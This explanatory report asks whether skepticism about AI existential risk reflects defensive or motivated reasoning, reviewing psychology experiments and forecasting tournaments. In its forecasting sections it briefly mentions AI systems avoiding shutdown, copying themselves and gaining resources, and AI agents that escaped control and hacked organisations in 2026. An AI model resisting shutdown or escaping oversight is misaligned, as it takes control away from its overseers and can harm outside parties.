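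Irritation often depends on repetition. An AI researcher whose relatives keep asking about killer robots may answer politely many times before snapping at one of them. People also change the subject because they are bored or want to stay friends. Some personal criticism of a speaker is relevant. Whether the speaker profits from a warning affects how much weight it deserves, but the speaker's personality usually doesn't.

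Anger is a normal response to a claim one thinks is false and harmful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead protect themselves by flooding the public with potential future risks. Someone who believes this will be angry about talk of extinction for the same reason many people are angry with the tobacco industry.

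Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of avoiders and 40% of reasoned dismissers get angry when someone presses them on AI risk. If we initially think a person is 50% likely to be an avoider, seeing them get angry raises that probability to 56%. But among skeptics who share Kayser-Bril's view, perhaps 70% of the reasoned dismissers would get angry, and anger would then lower the probability from 50% to 42%.

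What triggers someone's anger can help explain it. If an engineer who gets angry at AI risk arguments is equally angry when her company exaggerates what AI can cure, she may simply dislike false claims about her field. If she is calm about the exaggerations and loses her temper only when someone asks about the safety of her own project, a dislike of false claims doesn't explain her anger.

### Coffee drinkers and a frightening article

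Health researchers have better evidence on defensive reactions because they can give the same message to people it threatens and people it doesn't. Early studies compared smokers with non-smokers, but the two groups already held different beliefs about smoking, so later researchers chose less familiar risks.

In 1992, the psychologists Liberman and Chaiken had women read an article about evidence for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic breast disease, which it described as a precursor to cancer. In one version most of the evidence supported the link, and in the other most of it did not. According to *Self-Affirmation and the Processing of Health-Risk Information* (Napper, 2005), women who consumed a lot of caffeine believed in the link less than the other women did, whichever version they read. They also saw more weaknesses in the evidence for the link than in the evidence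 against it, while the other women saw about as many in each.

Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, later gave the more threatening article to 60 women at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. In the half of the experiment that repeated the earlier design, coffee drinkers rated their acceptance of the article's conclusions at 4.15 on a nine-point scale, and the other women rated theirs at 6.22.

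The coffee drinkers might have had an innocent reason for doubt, such as years of drinking coffee without harm. Kunda's 1987 coffee experiment makes this less likely, because men who drank a lot were as convinced as men who drank little. When Kunda told women in another experiment that the disease was common and that some doctors did not consider it a disease, those who drank a lot of coffee were as convinced as those who drank little.

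This changes almost nothing except how much people want a claim to be false. But a healthy woman may also find it more surprising that coffee is giving her a serious disease than a harmless one, and Renner's cholesterol study showed that surprise alone can make people more critical.

The doubtful coffee drinkers were not necessarily wrong. *Caffeine consumption and fibrocystic breast disease* (1984), a study of 1,700 women in Connecticut, did find that the odds of having the disease were 2.3 times higher in women who consumed over 500 milligrams of caffeine a day. But the article they read went further and concluded that caffeine posed a significant risk of breast cancer. Harvard Gazette's *Caffeine not associated with overall breast cancer risk* (2008) reports that researchers later followed 38,432 women for an average of ten years and found no overall link, although they could not rule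 out a higher risk for women with benign breast disease. A coffee drinker who rejected the article's conclusion because she disliked it would have ended up closer to the truth than one who accepted it.

### Affirming an unrelated value

Self-affirmation experiments are the strongest causal test of defensiveness in this area. Steele's theory is that people want to see themselves as good and capable, so they resist information that threatens this image. If they first strengthen the image in some other way, they should have less need to resist.

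Sherman and colleagues tested this with the same 60 women. Each woman ranked five kinds of value, including religious, political and aesthetic ones. After reading the article on caffeine, a randomly chosen half filled in a questionnaire about their highest-ranked value, and the rest filled in one about their lowest. Among coffee drinkers, acceptance of the article was 7.23 in the first group and 4.15 in the second. The coffee drinkers who had affirmed an important value also expected to cut down on caffeine much more.

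Random assignment makes this more convincing than a comparison between coffee drinkers and other women. Both groups of coffee drinkers should have had similar habits and beliefs about caffeine, and they read the same article. If thinking about religion or art made them accept more of the article, something other than the evidence had been keeping them from accepting it.

But the affirmed coffee drinkers accepted the article even more than the women who did not drink coffee, whose average after affirmation was 5.81. Perhaps they took it more seriously because it concerned them, or perhaps affirmation does something besides removing resistance. The experimenter told the women afterwards that the article contained false information, so accepting it more did not mean being more accurate.

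Three of the four main experiments in Napper's thesis suggested that affirmation reduced bias. In the other, affirmed people were less sensitive to the difference between articles with strong arguments and articles with weak ones. This is a further reason for caution, because someone who accepts a bad argument more readily has not become more objective.

Later experiments have also found much smaller effects. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis, combines the results of many experiments and expresses effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

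| Outcome | Tests | People | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intention to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Later behavior | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

With an average effect of 0.17, the typical affirmed person accepted the message more than about 57% of unaffirmed people did; with no effect, that figure would be 50%. The effect on the Stanford coffee drinkers works out to more than two standard deviations, which is implausibly large compared with this average and comes from only 28 women.

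It is also odd that affirmation changed behavior more than beliefs. If it worked by making people accept the evidence, one might expect the opposite. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), another meta-analysis, found that the size of the effect on people's intentions did not predict the size of the effect on their behavior. Affirmation seems to have an effect, but researchers don't know exactly how it works.

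Self-affirmation has produced worse results in politics than in health. Eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on topics such as conspiracy theories, false factual beliefs and hostility between parties. None of the experiments produced the results the theory predicts, and the average effect on the people who should have felt most threatened was almost exactly zero. Some of the samples were small, and the teams could not directly check that the exercise had made people feel affirmed, but the method still looks unreliable outside health.

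Nobody appears to have tested affirmation with arguments for AI existential risk. The closest research is about jobs. For example, Nunes (2026), in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, tested whether affirmation made 200 people more willing to accept AI at work.

An experimenter could ask skeptics to write about friendship or religion before they read Russell's argument. Intellectual achievement would be a poor topic, because machines that outperform people may threaten that source of pride. Half the skeptics should read a deliberately weak argument instead, to check whether affirmation just makes people agreeable. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, the experiment would need about 540 people in each group it compared. Even then, it would show only that some of the resistance was defensive on average, so the engineer's colleague could not use it to find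 out whether she was defensive.

### Death, grief and invented scientists

Much less evidence supports claims about defensiveness toward AI risk in particular. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction remind people of their own death, which leads them to minimize or reject the message. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best.

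That result is useful to campaigners, but a message can also fail because people find it unconvincing. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to dangers outside their experience, and either problem could produce the same result without any fear. They also report strong public interest in suicides connected with chatbots, which is hard to explain if people turn away from reminders of death. *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that people with more existential anxiety about AI rely more on defenses such as repression and denial, but it presents this as a hypothesis, without results.

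The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg claims more broadly that society is in the first stage of grief. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he writes that people who call AI a bubble and its output "slop" are in denial because humans may soon lose their intellectual supremacy. He calls their story a "societal defense mechanism".

Rosenberg supports this with evidence that AI is improving and that companies are investing in it. He was right that progress had not stalled, but people can get a forecast wrong without grieving. He is also writing about people who doubt AI's progress, while this report is about people who dismiss its risks. Someone who expects superhuman AI within five years can still think it will be safe.

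In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters, the lawyer Richard Stevens replies to another version of Rosenberg's essay. Stevens objects that Rosenberg accuses people of denial without naming any of them, so readers cannot check what they said. He also says that Rosenberg moves from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a way of coping with distress. Showing that someone rejects established facts does not show that they are coping with distress. These are good objections, but naming the deniers would only have established their opinions, and Rosenberg would still have needed evidence that they were grieving.

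The grief theory also fits too many reactions. Stevens lists the stages as denial, bargaining, anger, depression and acceptance, and Bratton, in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, applies the same idea to "grief-laden vitriol" against AI. A calm skeptic can then be in denial, one who shouts in the anger stage, and one who changes their mind in acceptance. Rosenberg could test the theory by predicting that people who take the most pride in human intelligence will be the most likely to deny AI's progress, and then surveying them. Ridicule would be a poor test because he uses it himself, suggesting that the critics were "probably too busy buying worthless land in the metaverse" to notice earlier bubbles.

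A forum essay gives five psychological reasons why people dismiss AI existential risk, each illustrated by an invented character. A manager thinks of his career, a scientist copes with anxiety by denying its cause, and a young researcher drops her slides on extinction because respected speakers sounded confident. A podcast host cannot picture the catastrophe, and a software developer is put off by emotional activists. The author accepts that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, but leaves them aside.

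These characters show how each motive could work, but they are not evidence of how common it is. The scientist gets annoyed with a journalist and says that his team spent six months on safety testing, that people supervise critical systems, and that a prominent pessimist has made a false prediction. Readers know he is in denial only because the author told them about his unhappy childhood. A scientist with a happy childhood who had answered the same question all week could say the same things in the same tone. The podcast host asks for a concrete scenario, which may be a reasonable request for evidence.

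Real people's accounts of themselves are better evidence. One reader of the essay admitted finding the arguments convincing but the conclusion silly, and falling back on comparisons with nineteenth-century fears about electricity. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is now worried about AI, has said that it is hard for one's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous. PauseAI quotes him as saying, "I didn't want to think too much about it". He was looking back after changing his mind, and people can misremember their motives. He also described not thinking about the subject, which an observer would not have seen as anger or ridicule.

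### Calm skeptics and frightened people

Successful avoidance should make a person calm, because its purpose is to remove distress. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease who refused the test planned their lives as if they were healthy. An executive may also have years of practice staying calm in front of reporters.

The reasons people give may not reveal their resistance either. Sherman and colleagues asked the women to list their thoughts about the caffeine article. Unaffirmed coffee drinkers accepted the article far less than affirmed ones did, but their thoughts were no more negative. Among all the affirmed women, those with more positive thoughts tended to accept the article more, but among the unaffirmed women, thoughts and acceptance were almost unrelated.

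Fear is an equally poor sign that a belief is unfounded. A tenant who smells gas is frightened because she thinks there is a leak, and her fear doesn't affect whether there is one. Most people who concluded that AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone would be afraid too. Their fear would be more suspicious if it had led them to that conclusion. PauseAI says that fear often sets in only after people have thought about the risk for a long time. If that is true, it suggests that the belief often comes first.

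Fear can still make people worse at judging arguments. *Introduction of section persuasion for the purpose of cancer risk* describes a study by Jepson and Chaiken in which people with a chronic fear of cancer noticed fewer logical errors in messages about cancer. In two experiments in *The processing of fear-arousing communications*, people who felt vulnerable to a serious health risk were biased against the evidence of danger but in favor of the recommended remedy, which on balance made them easier to persuade. Someone frightened by AI might therefore look for flaws in Russell's argument but accept a safety plan too readily.

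## Does failure to update show avoidance?

The engineer finally tells her colleague that she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. He lends her Russell's book, they argue about it over several lunches, and a month later she still says 1%. He takes this as proof that nothing could change her mind, but he hasn't worked out how much a fair-minded person in her position would have changed her estimate. Sometimes a fair-minded person would have no reason to change it.

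### How far a person should move

People should update their estimates when they learn something new. If the engineer already knew Russell's argument and took it into account when she settled on 1%, raising her estimate after hearing it again would count the same evidence twice. A second hearing can still help if she misunderstood a step the first time or if her colleague adds something. Otherwise her estimate should stay at 1%, just as it should stay at 50% if she had started there.

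Real news may also move a skeptic less than an observer expects. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example from their work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks of an event that has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate will rise to 3.37%. If it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 0.41%. The possible rise and fall cancel out, as Bayes' rule requires:

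0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

This skeptic treats the event as substantial evidence, since they think it is about three and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Yet they might describe both 1% and 3.37% as "very unlikely", so an observer would notice no change. There is also an 80% chance that the event won't happen, in which case the skeptic should become less worried. The event is about as informative as the best question that a typical skeptic in the institute's main study on AI could find.

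The lower a person's estimate of AI risk, the less they should expect it to rise past a given level. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. They should therefore expect to stay at or below 1% most of the time, which can look like stubbornness. Their 0.1% may still be unreasonable, since wishful thinking may have lowered it.

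### Newcomers and experts at the same talk

If people update on new information, an argument should move newcomers more than people who already know it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports this pattern at an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

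About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
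|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about superintelligence. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and any who left unimpressed are missing from the results. The two experts who moved down are too few to establish a trend.

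The study is still useful here because the audience was not skeptical. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI specialists asked a similar question in 2023. The ten experts in the room started at about the same level as everyone else, and eight of them did not change their answer after an hour of discussion about catastrophe. They had probably heard most of it before, and they can hardly have been avoiding a conclusion that many of them already thought as likely as not.

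Field's survey gave each AI specialist one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was an excerpt from Russell, one came from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and one was a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, was the control because it didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading, and 87 of the 111 continued past the text. Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the control.

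Field suggests that people may be defensive and may also find it hard to change their beliefs. That is possible, but the experiment had only about 22 readers per text, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Its five-point scale would also miss many real changes, since a reader whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 3% could still agree that the risks are overstated. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from data points, and another that it offered drama without evidence. A defensive reader might say these things too, but they are relevant objections to a forecast.

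### Eight weeks of argument

A short text may be too little to change anyone's mind about extinction, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The skeptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them.

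The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views and find questions that might change their minds. The institute paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

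Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than the one used so far in this report. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Losing control of the future to AI would not count if most people survived it.

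| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

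After an earlier tournament that had also failed to bring the two sides together, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not really absorbed the argument for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants said that skeptics see extinction as a chain of unlikely steps, think that killing everyone is very hard, and distrust theories without real examples, which was much the same as what the skeptics had said about themselves. The skeptics could also describe the case for concern, including rapid progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and competition that makes companies careless. Some participants still felt that their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without feeling its force, but ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for why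 these skeptics did not change their minds.

Avoidance is not a very good explanation either. The skeptics spent more than twice as long on the project as their opponents, and many considered their own risk estimates worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Someone who wanted to stop thinking about the danger would be unlikely to spend 80 hours on it, even if paid.

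Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility of a motive. They write that the lack of agreement raises the question of how much people's beliefs come from explicit argument, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and from "potentially non-epistemic factors" (influences unrelated to truth). They cite Kunda here. But they did not measure motives, and the remark applies to both groups. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute also mentions personality. The skeptics may have been more conscientious, since they met more deadlines and answered more emails, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

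Experts often fail to converge on less frightening subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much an observer can learn when a skeptic's estimate does not rise. Six of the 11 skeptics, or 55%, did not genuinely raise theirs. If none of them was avoiding the argument, and if an avoider would never raise an estimate, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. A 50% suspicion of avoidance should then rise to about 65%. That increase is generous because it assumes the observer can see tiny changes. No skeptic finished above 2%, so an observer looking for a dramatic change of mind would have seen none and learned almost nothing.

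### A disagreement about timing

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being, and the concerned participants gave 40%.

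The two groups disagreed mainly about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. The participants spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing their views without settling which comparison was better. Someone could make either comparison without wanting its conclusion to be true.

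This does give a way to check the skeptics' consistency. Their estimate for this century was low partly because they spread the danger over a thousand years. A skeptic who comes to believe that AI will displace humans by 2060 should move a good part of that 30% into this century. One who accepts the new date but keeps the old estimate needs another reason for it.

### What they said would change their minds

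The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. The table gives the medians for six of the questions. Each median was taken separately, so the figures in a row need not average out exactly.

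| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change theirs | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
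| Major advances in lethal technologies | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| War between major powers | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 10% | 20% | 23.8% |

The question in the first row did the most to bring the two sides together. It asked about the findings of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only 5%. But the skeptics had asked for demonstrations, and here they named one, saying that a positive finding would multiply their estimate by ten.

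Each group also expected to be influenced by its own experts. The superforecasters would take notice if other superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned group would if safety researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely be inferring that their trusted peers had seen important new evidence than simply conforming.

Answers like these make failure to update much easier to judge, because observers no longer have to guess how far a person should move. The last row, for example, covers an event like AI's recent solutions to famous mathematical problems. In 2023, the skeptics thought such an event twice as likely as the concerned group did, and they said it would barely affect their estimate. The concerned group's median was lower if it happened. A skeptic from the study who doesn't update on the recent solutions is therefore doing what they said they would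 do, even though a concerned observer might expect the news to change their mind.

The question about copying, resources and shutdown would be a harder test. The AI agents that escaped control and hacked other organizations in the summer of 2026 are relevant to that question, but escaping once does not establish all three abilities. Most of the study's questions remain open until 2030. If testers report a clear positive finding before then, and a skeptic who promised to move to 1% stays at 0.1%, the broken promise will be much better evidence of avoidance than what the engineer's colleague learned at lunch.

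Even then, the two sides may picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a concerned person asked about an AI that resists being shut down may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines something harmless that technically meets the conditions. If the harmless version occurs, the skeptic can fairly say that they had not meant that version when they promised to become more worried. To prevent this dispute, the skeptic would have to say in advance which versions count.

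### When AI moved faster than people expected

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

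By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

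Superforecasters' predictions about climate technology make it less likely that they underestimated AI because they found faster progress frightening. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture less carbon dioxide from the air than experts did, and the true figure was far lower still. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain why superforecasters did worse on AI and better on hydrogen, while a wish for weak AI would explain only their errors about AI.

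The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risks, so an outsider can't use these results to decide which group to trust about extinction. But the superforecasters did learn that some of their own expectations were wrong. Whether that should have made them more worried depends on how each of them connects progress with danger.

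Later figures show what such a connection might look like. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and gives slow progress an 80% chance and rapid progress 20% should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If better-than-expected results shift those chances to 50% each, the overall risk should rise to 6%. Leaving it at 3.6% would be inconsistent unless the person had also become more optimistic about safety.

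The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have asked the tournament's participants for new risk estimates, so nobody can say whether they passed this test. It has followed a separate panel, whose members rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On their scale, electricity is level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is level 9, a technology of the millennium. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with their ratings about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

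The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and roughly half the gap between the groups disappeared. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that generalists refuse to respond to news about AI. But the scale measures the size of AI's effect, not its danger. In the later survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Do people update less on bad news?

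Some psychologists think nearly everyone gives bad news too little weight. In a 2011 experiment, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, told them how often these things happen to similar people, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average rate was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher.

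The adversarial collaboration offers little support for this finding when changes are measured in odds. The concerned participants' median fell by a factor of 1.33, which was good news for them, and the skeptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2. The result appears to fit the finding better in percentage points, with a fall of 5 points for the concerned group and a rise of only 0.02 for the skeptics, but even a large relative change to a probability near zero is small in percentage points.

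Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the asymmetry in Sharot's experiment is a statistical artefact, because the method can make reasoners who follow Bayes' rule look optimistic. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A woman thinks that 30% of people get a certain disease, but she has healthy habits that halve her odds, so she puts her own risk at about 18%. The experimenter tells her that the true average is 20%. Because this is higher than 18%, the experimenter records it as bad news and expects her estimate to rise. But she has just learned that the disease is rarer than she thought, so her estimate should fall to about 11%.

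She has reasoned correctly, but the experiment counts her as someone who ignored bad news. The opposite mistake can occur with people who have unhealthy habits. But if most people have good reason to think they are at lower risk than average, the errors will mostly involve bad news.

In 2017, Sharot and Neil Garrett defended the original finding, reporting that it survived three tests designed to answer Shah's criticisms. But in 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry with neutral events, which nobody had reason to be optimistic about. This is a serious problem because it shows that the method can produce an apparent preference for good news even when the news is neither good nor bad.

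Even if the asymmetry is real, it would be hard to apply to the engineer. Sharot could tell people how common robbery was, and so had a standard for how far they should revise their estimates. There is no such standard for the engineer, because nobody knows how often civilizations survive the invention of superhuman AI.

### Changes of mind that people can see coming

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a failure to update that people can detect in themselves without new evidence. People may give a low estimate of the risk from AI today but expect to be much more worried once they see very advanced AI. If they also expect to see it, they should be more worried already.

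The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. A skeptic who expected to put the risk at 10% when that happened should already put it at 9% or more. They could justify a lower estimate only by arguing that their future alarm would be a mistake. Carlsmith recognized this problem in himself when new language models made the danger feel more real to him, even though he had expected such progress.

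The engineer's colleague could apply this idea at their next lunch by asking what she would think if a machine could do her whole job, and how likely she considers that, instead of repeating Russell's argument. If she says that she would be terrified and that it will probably happen within ten years, her answers conflict with her 1% estimate. She might have been avoiding the thought, or she might never have compared the two beliefs. He will learn more from her reaction when she compares them than from her reaction to a familiar argument.

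When people change their minds in public, others can check their reasons. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters who are worried about AI, pushed back their predicted dates for human-level AI during 2025, then moved them earlier at the start of 2026. Moving in both directions is a good sign, because someone who keeps revising a forecast in the same direction should eventually anticipate the next revision.

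In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change in his views. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, citing its rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. His announcement was about timing, not danger, but he stated his old view, his new view and the evidence that came between them, which most people on either side have not done. By Carlsmith's standard, it still matters how surprising that evidence was. If Patel had already thought in the spring that AI would probably solve famous mathematical problems by the autumn, he should have changed his mind then.

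## Can a designed test do better than watching behaviour?

When the engineer kept her estimate at 1%, her colleague could not tell how far a fair-minded person with her beliefs would have moved. Michael Thaler, an economist at University College London, designed a test that avoids this problem. He gives people a message that should not affect how much they trust its source, and checks whether they trust the source more when they like the message.

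### A message that should say nothing about its source

Thaler introduced the design in *The Fake News Effect* (2024) and found motivated reasoning about politically charged subjects such as immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Thaler also used it in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) to study good and bad news about the world. One question was what percentage of children with a certain type of leukemia survive for at least five years.

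A participant first gives the number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, say 60%. A computer then randomly chooses between a source that always tells the truth and one that always lies, without telling her which it chose. The source tells her that the answer is greater than 60%. She then estimates the chance that the source is the truthful one. She can earn more by answering honestly at each stage.

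She said there was a 50% chance that the true figure was above 60%, so by her estimate a truthful source had a 50% chance of saying "greater". A lying source says "greater" when the true figure is below 60%, which she also thought had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should still think there is a 50% chance that the source is truthful. The same is true if the message says "less".

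In ordinary studies of how people respond to evidence, a participant can justify distrust by pointing to what she already believed. Here, her beliefs about leukemia are already part of her guess, and she has no history with the source. Thaler's model adds a term for motive to Bayes' rule:

log odds after the message = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio) + effect of the wish

The odds before the message are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1, so the first two terms are zero and only the wish should move her answer. Across good and bad news, people gave the truthful source about a 58% chance, so they were slightly too trusting overall. Thaler therefore compared their trust in welcome and unwelcome messages.

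He ran two experiments in 2019 with about 1,500 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs.

| Subject of the message | Extra trust in welcome messages, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own performance in the experiment | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Facts that favor the participant's political party | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Good news about the world, such as lower infant mortality | −0.2 | 0.7 |

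People trusted messages more when they flattered them or their party, but good news about the world had no detectable effect on trust. The partisan bias was real but small. The gap was 5.3 points, which means people put the odds that a message was true about a quarter higher when it was welcome than when it was unwelcome. Nearly all of the gap came from people whose first guess already favored their party more than the facts did. Their gap was 7.5 points, compared with 0.4 for everyone else, which suggests that the same motive had influenced what they believed before the experiment.

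If people don't distort their reasoning to believe good news, such as that fewer children die, a general wish for the world to be safe may explain little of the skepticism about extinction from AI. Threats to identity or self-image look like better explanations, so the engineer's career may matter more than her fear. But the good news Thaler tested was mostly about other people, while an AI catastrophe would kill the participant too. He leaves open the possibility that people distort beliefs about their own well-being.

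The design depends on the first guess being honest. Suppose a partisan thinks a crime rate is 40% but says 30% to sound moderate. She should then trust a message that the rate is above 30%, because it agrees with what she believes. If a higher rate also suits her party, she will look biased even though she isn't. Thaler pays people for accurate guesses to discourage this, but some may still misreport what they believe.

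The test also works much better for groups than for individuals. Ratings varied so widely that a person with an average partisan bias would have to answer hundreds of questions before anyone could tell the bias from chance.

### A version for AI risk

Nobody appears to have used Thaler's design to study AI risk, so this is a proposal. The questions would need checkable answers, which rules out asking whether AI will cause extinction. An experimenter could ask what share of AI researchers in a particular survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher, or in what share of trials an AI system resisted shutdown.

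Suppose the engineer guesses that 20% of the researchers gave such an answer. She should give a message a 50% chance of being truthful whether it says the true share is higher or lower. If skeptics on average rated messages that made the danger look smaller 60% likely to be truthful, and messages that made it look larger 50% likely, their beliefs about AI could not explain the difference.

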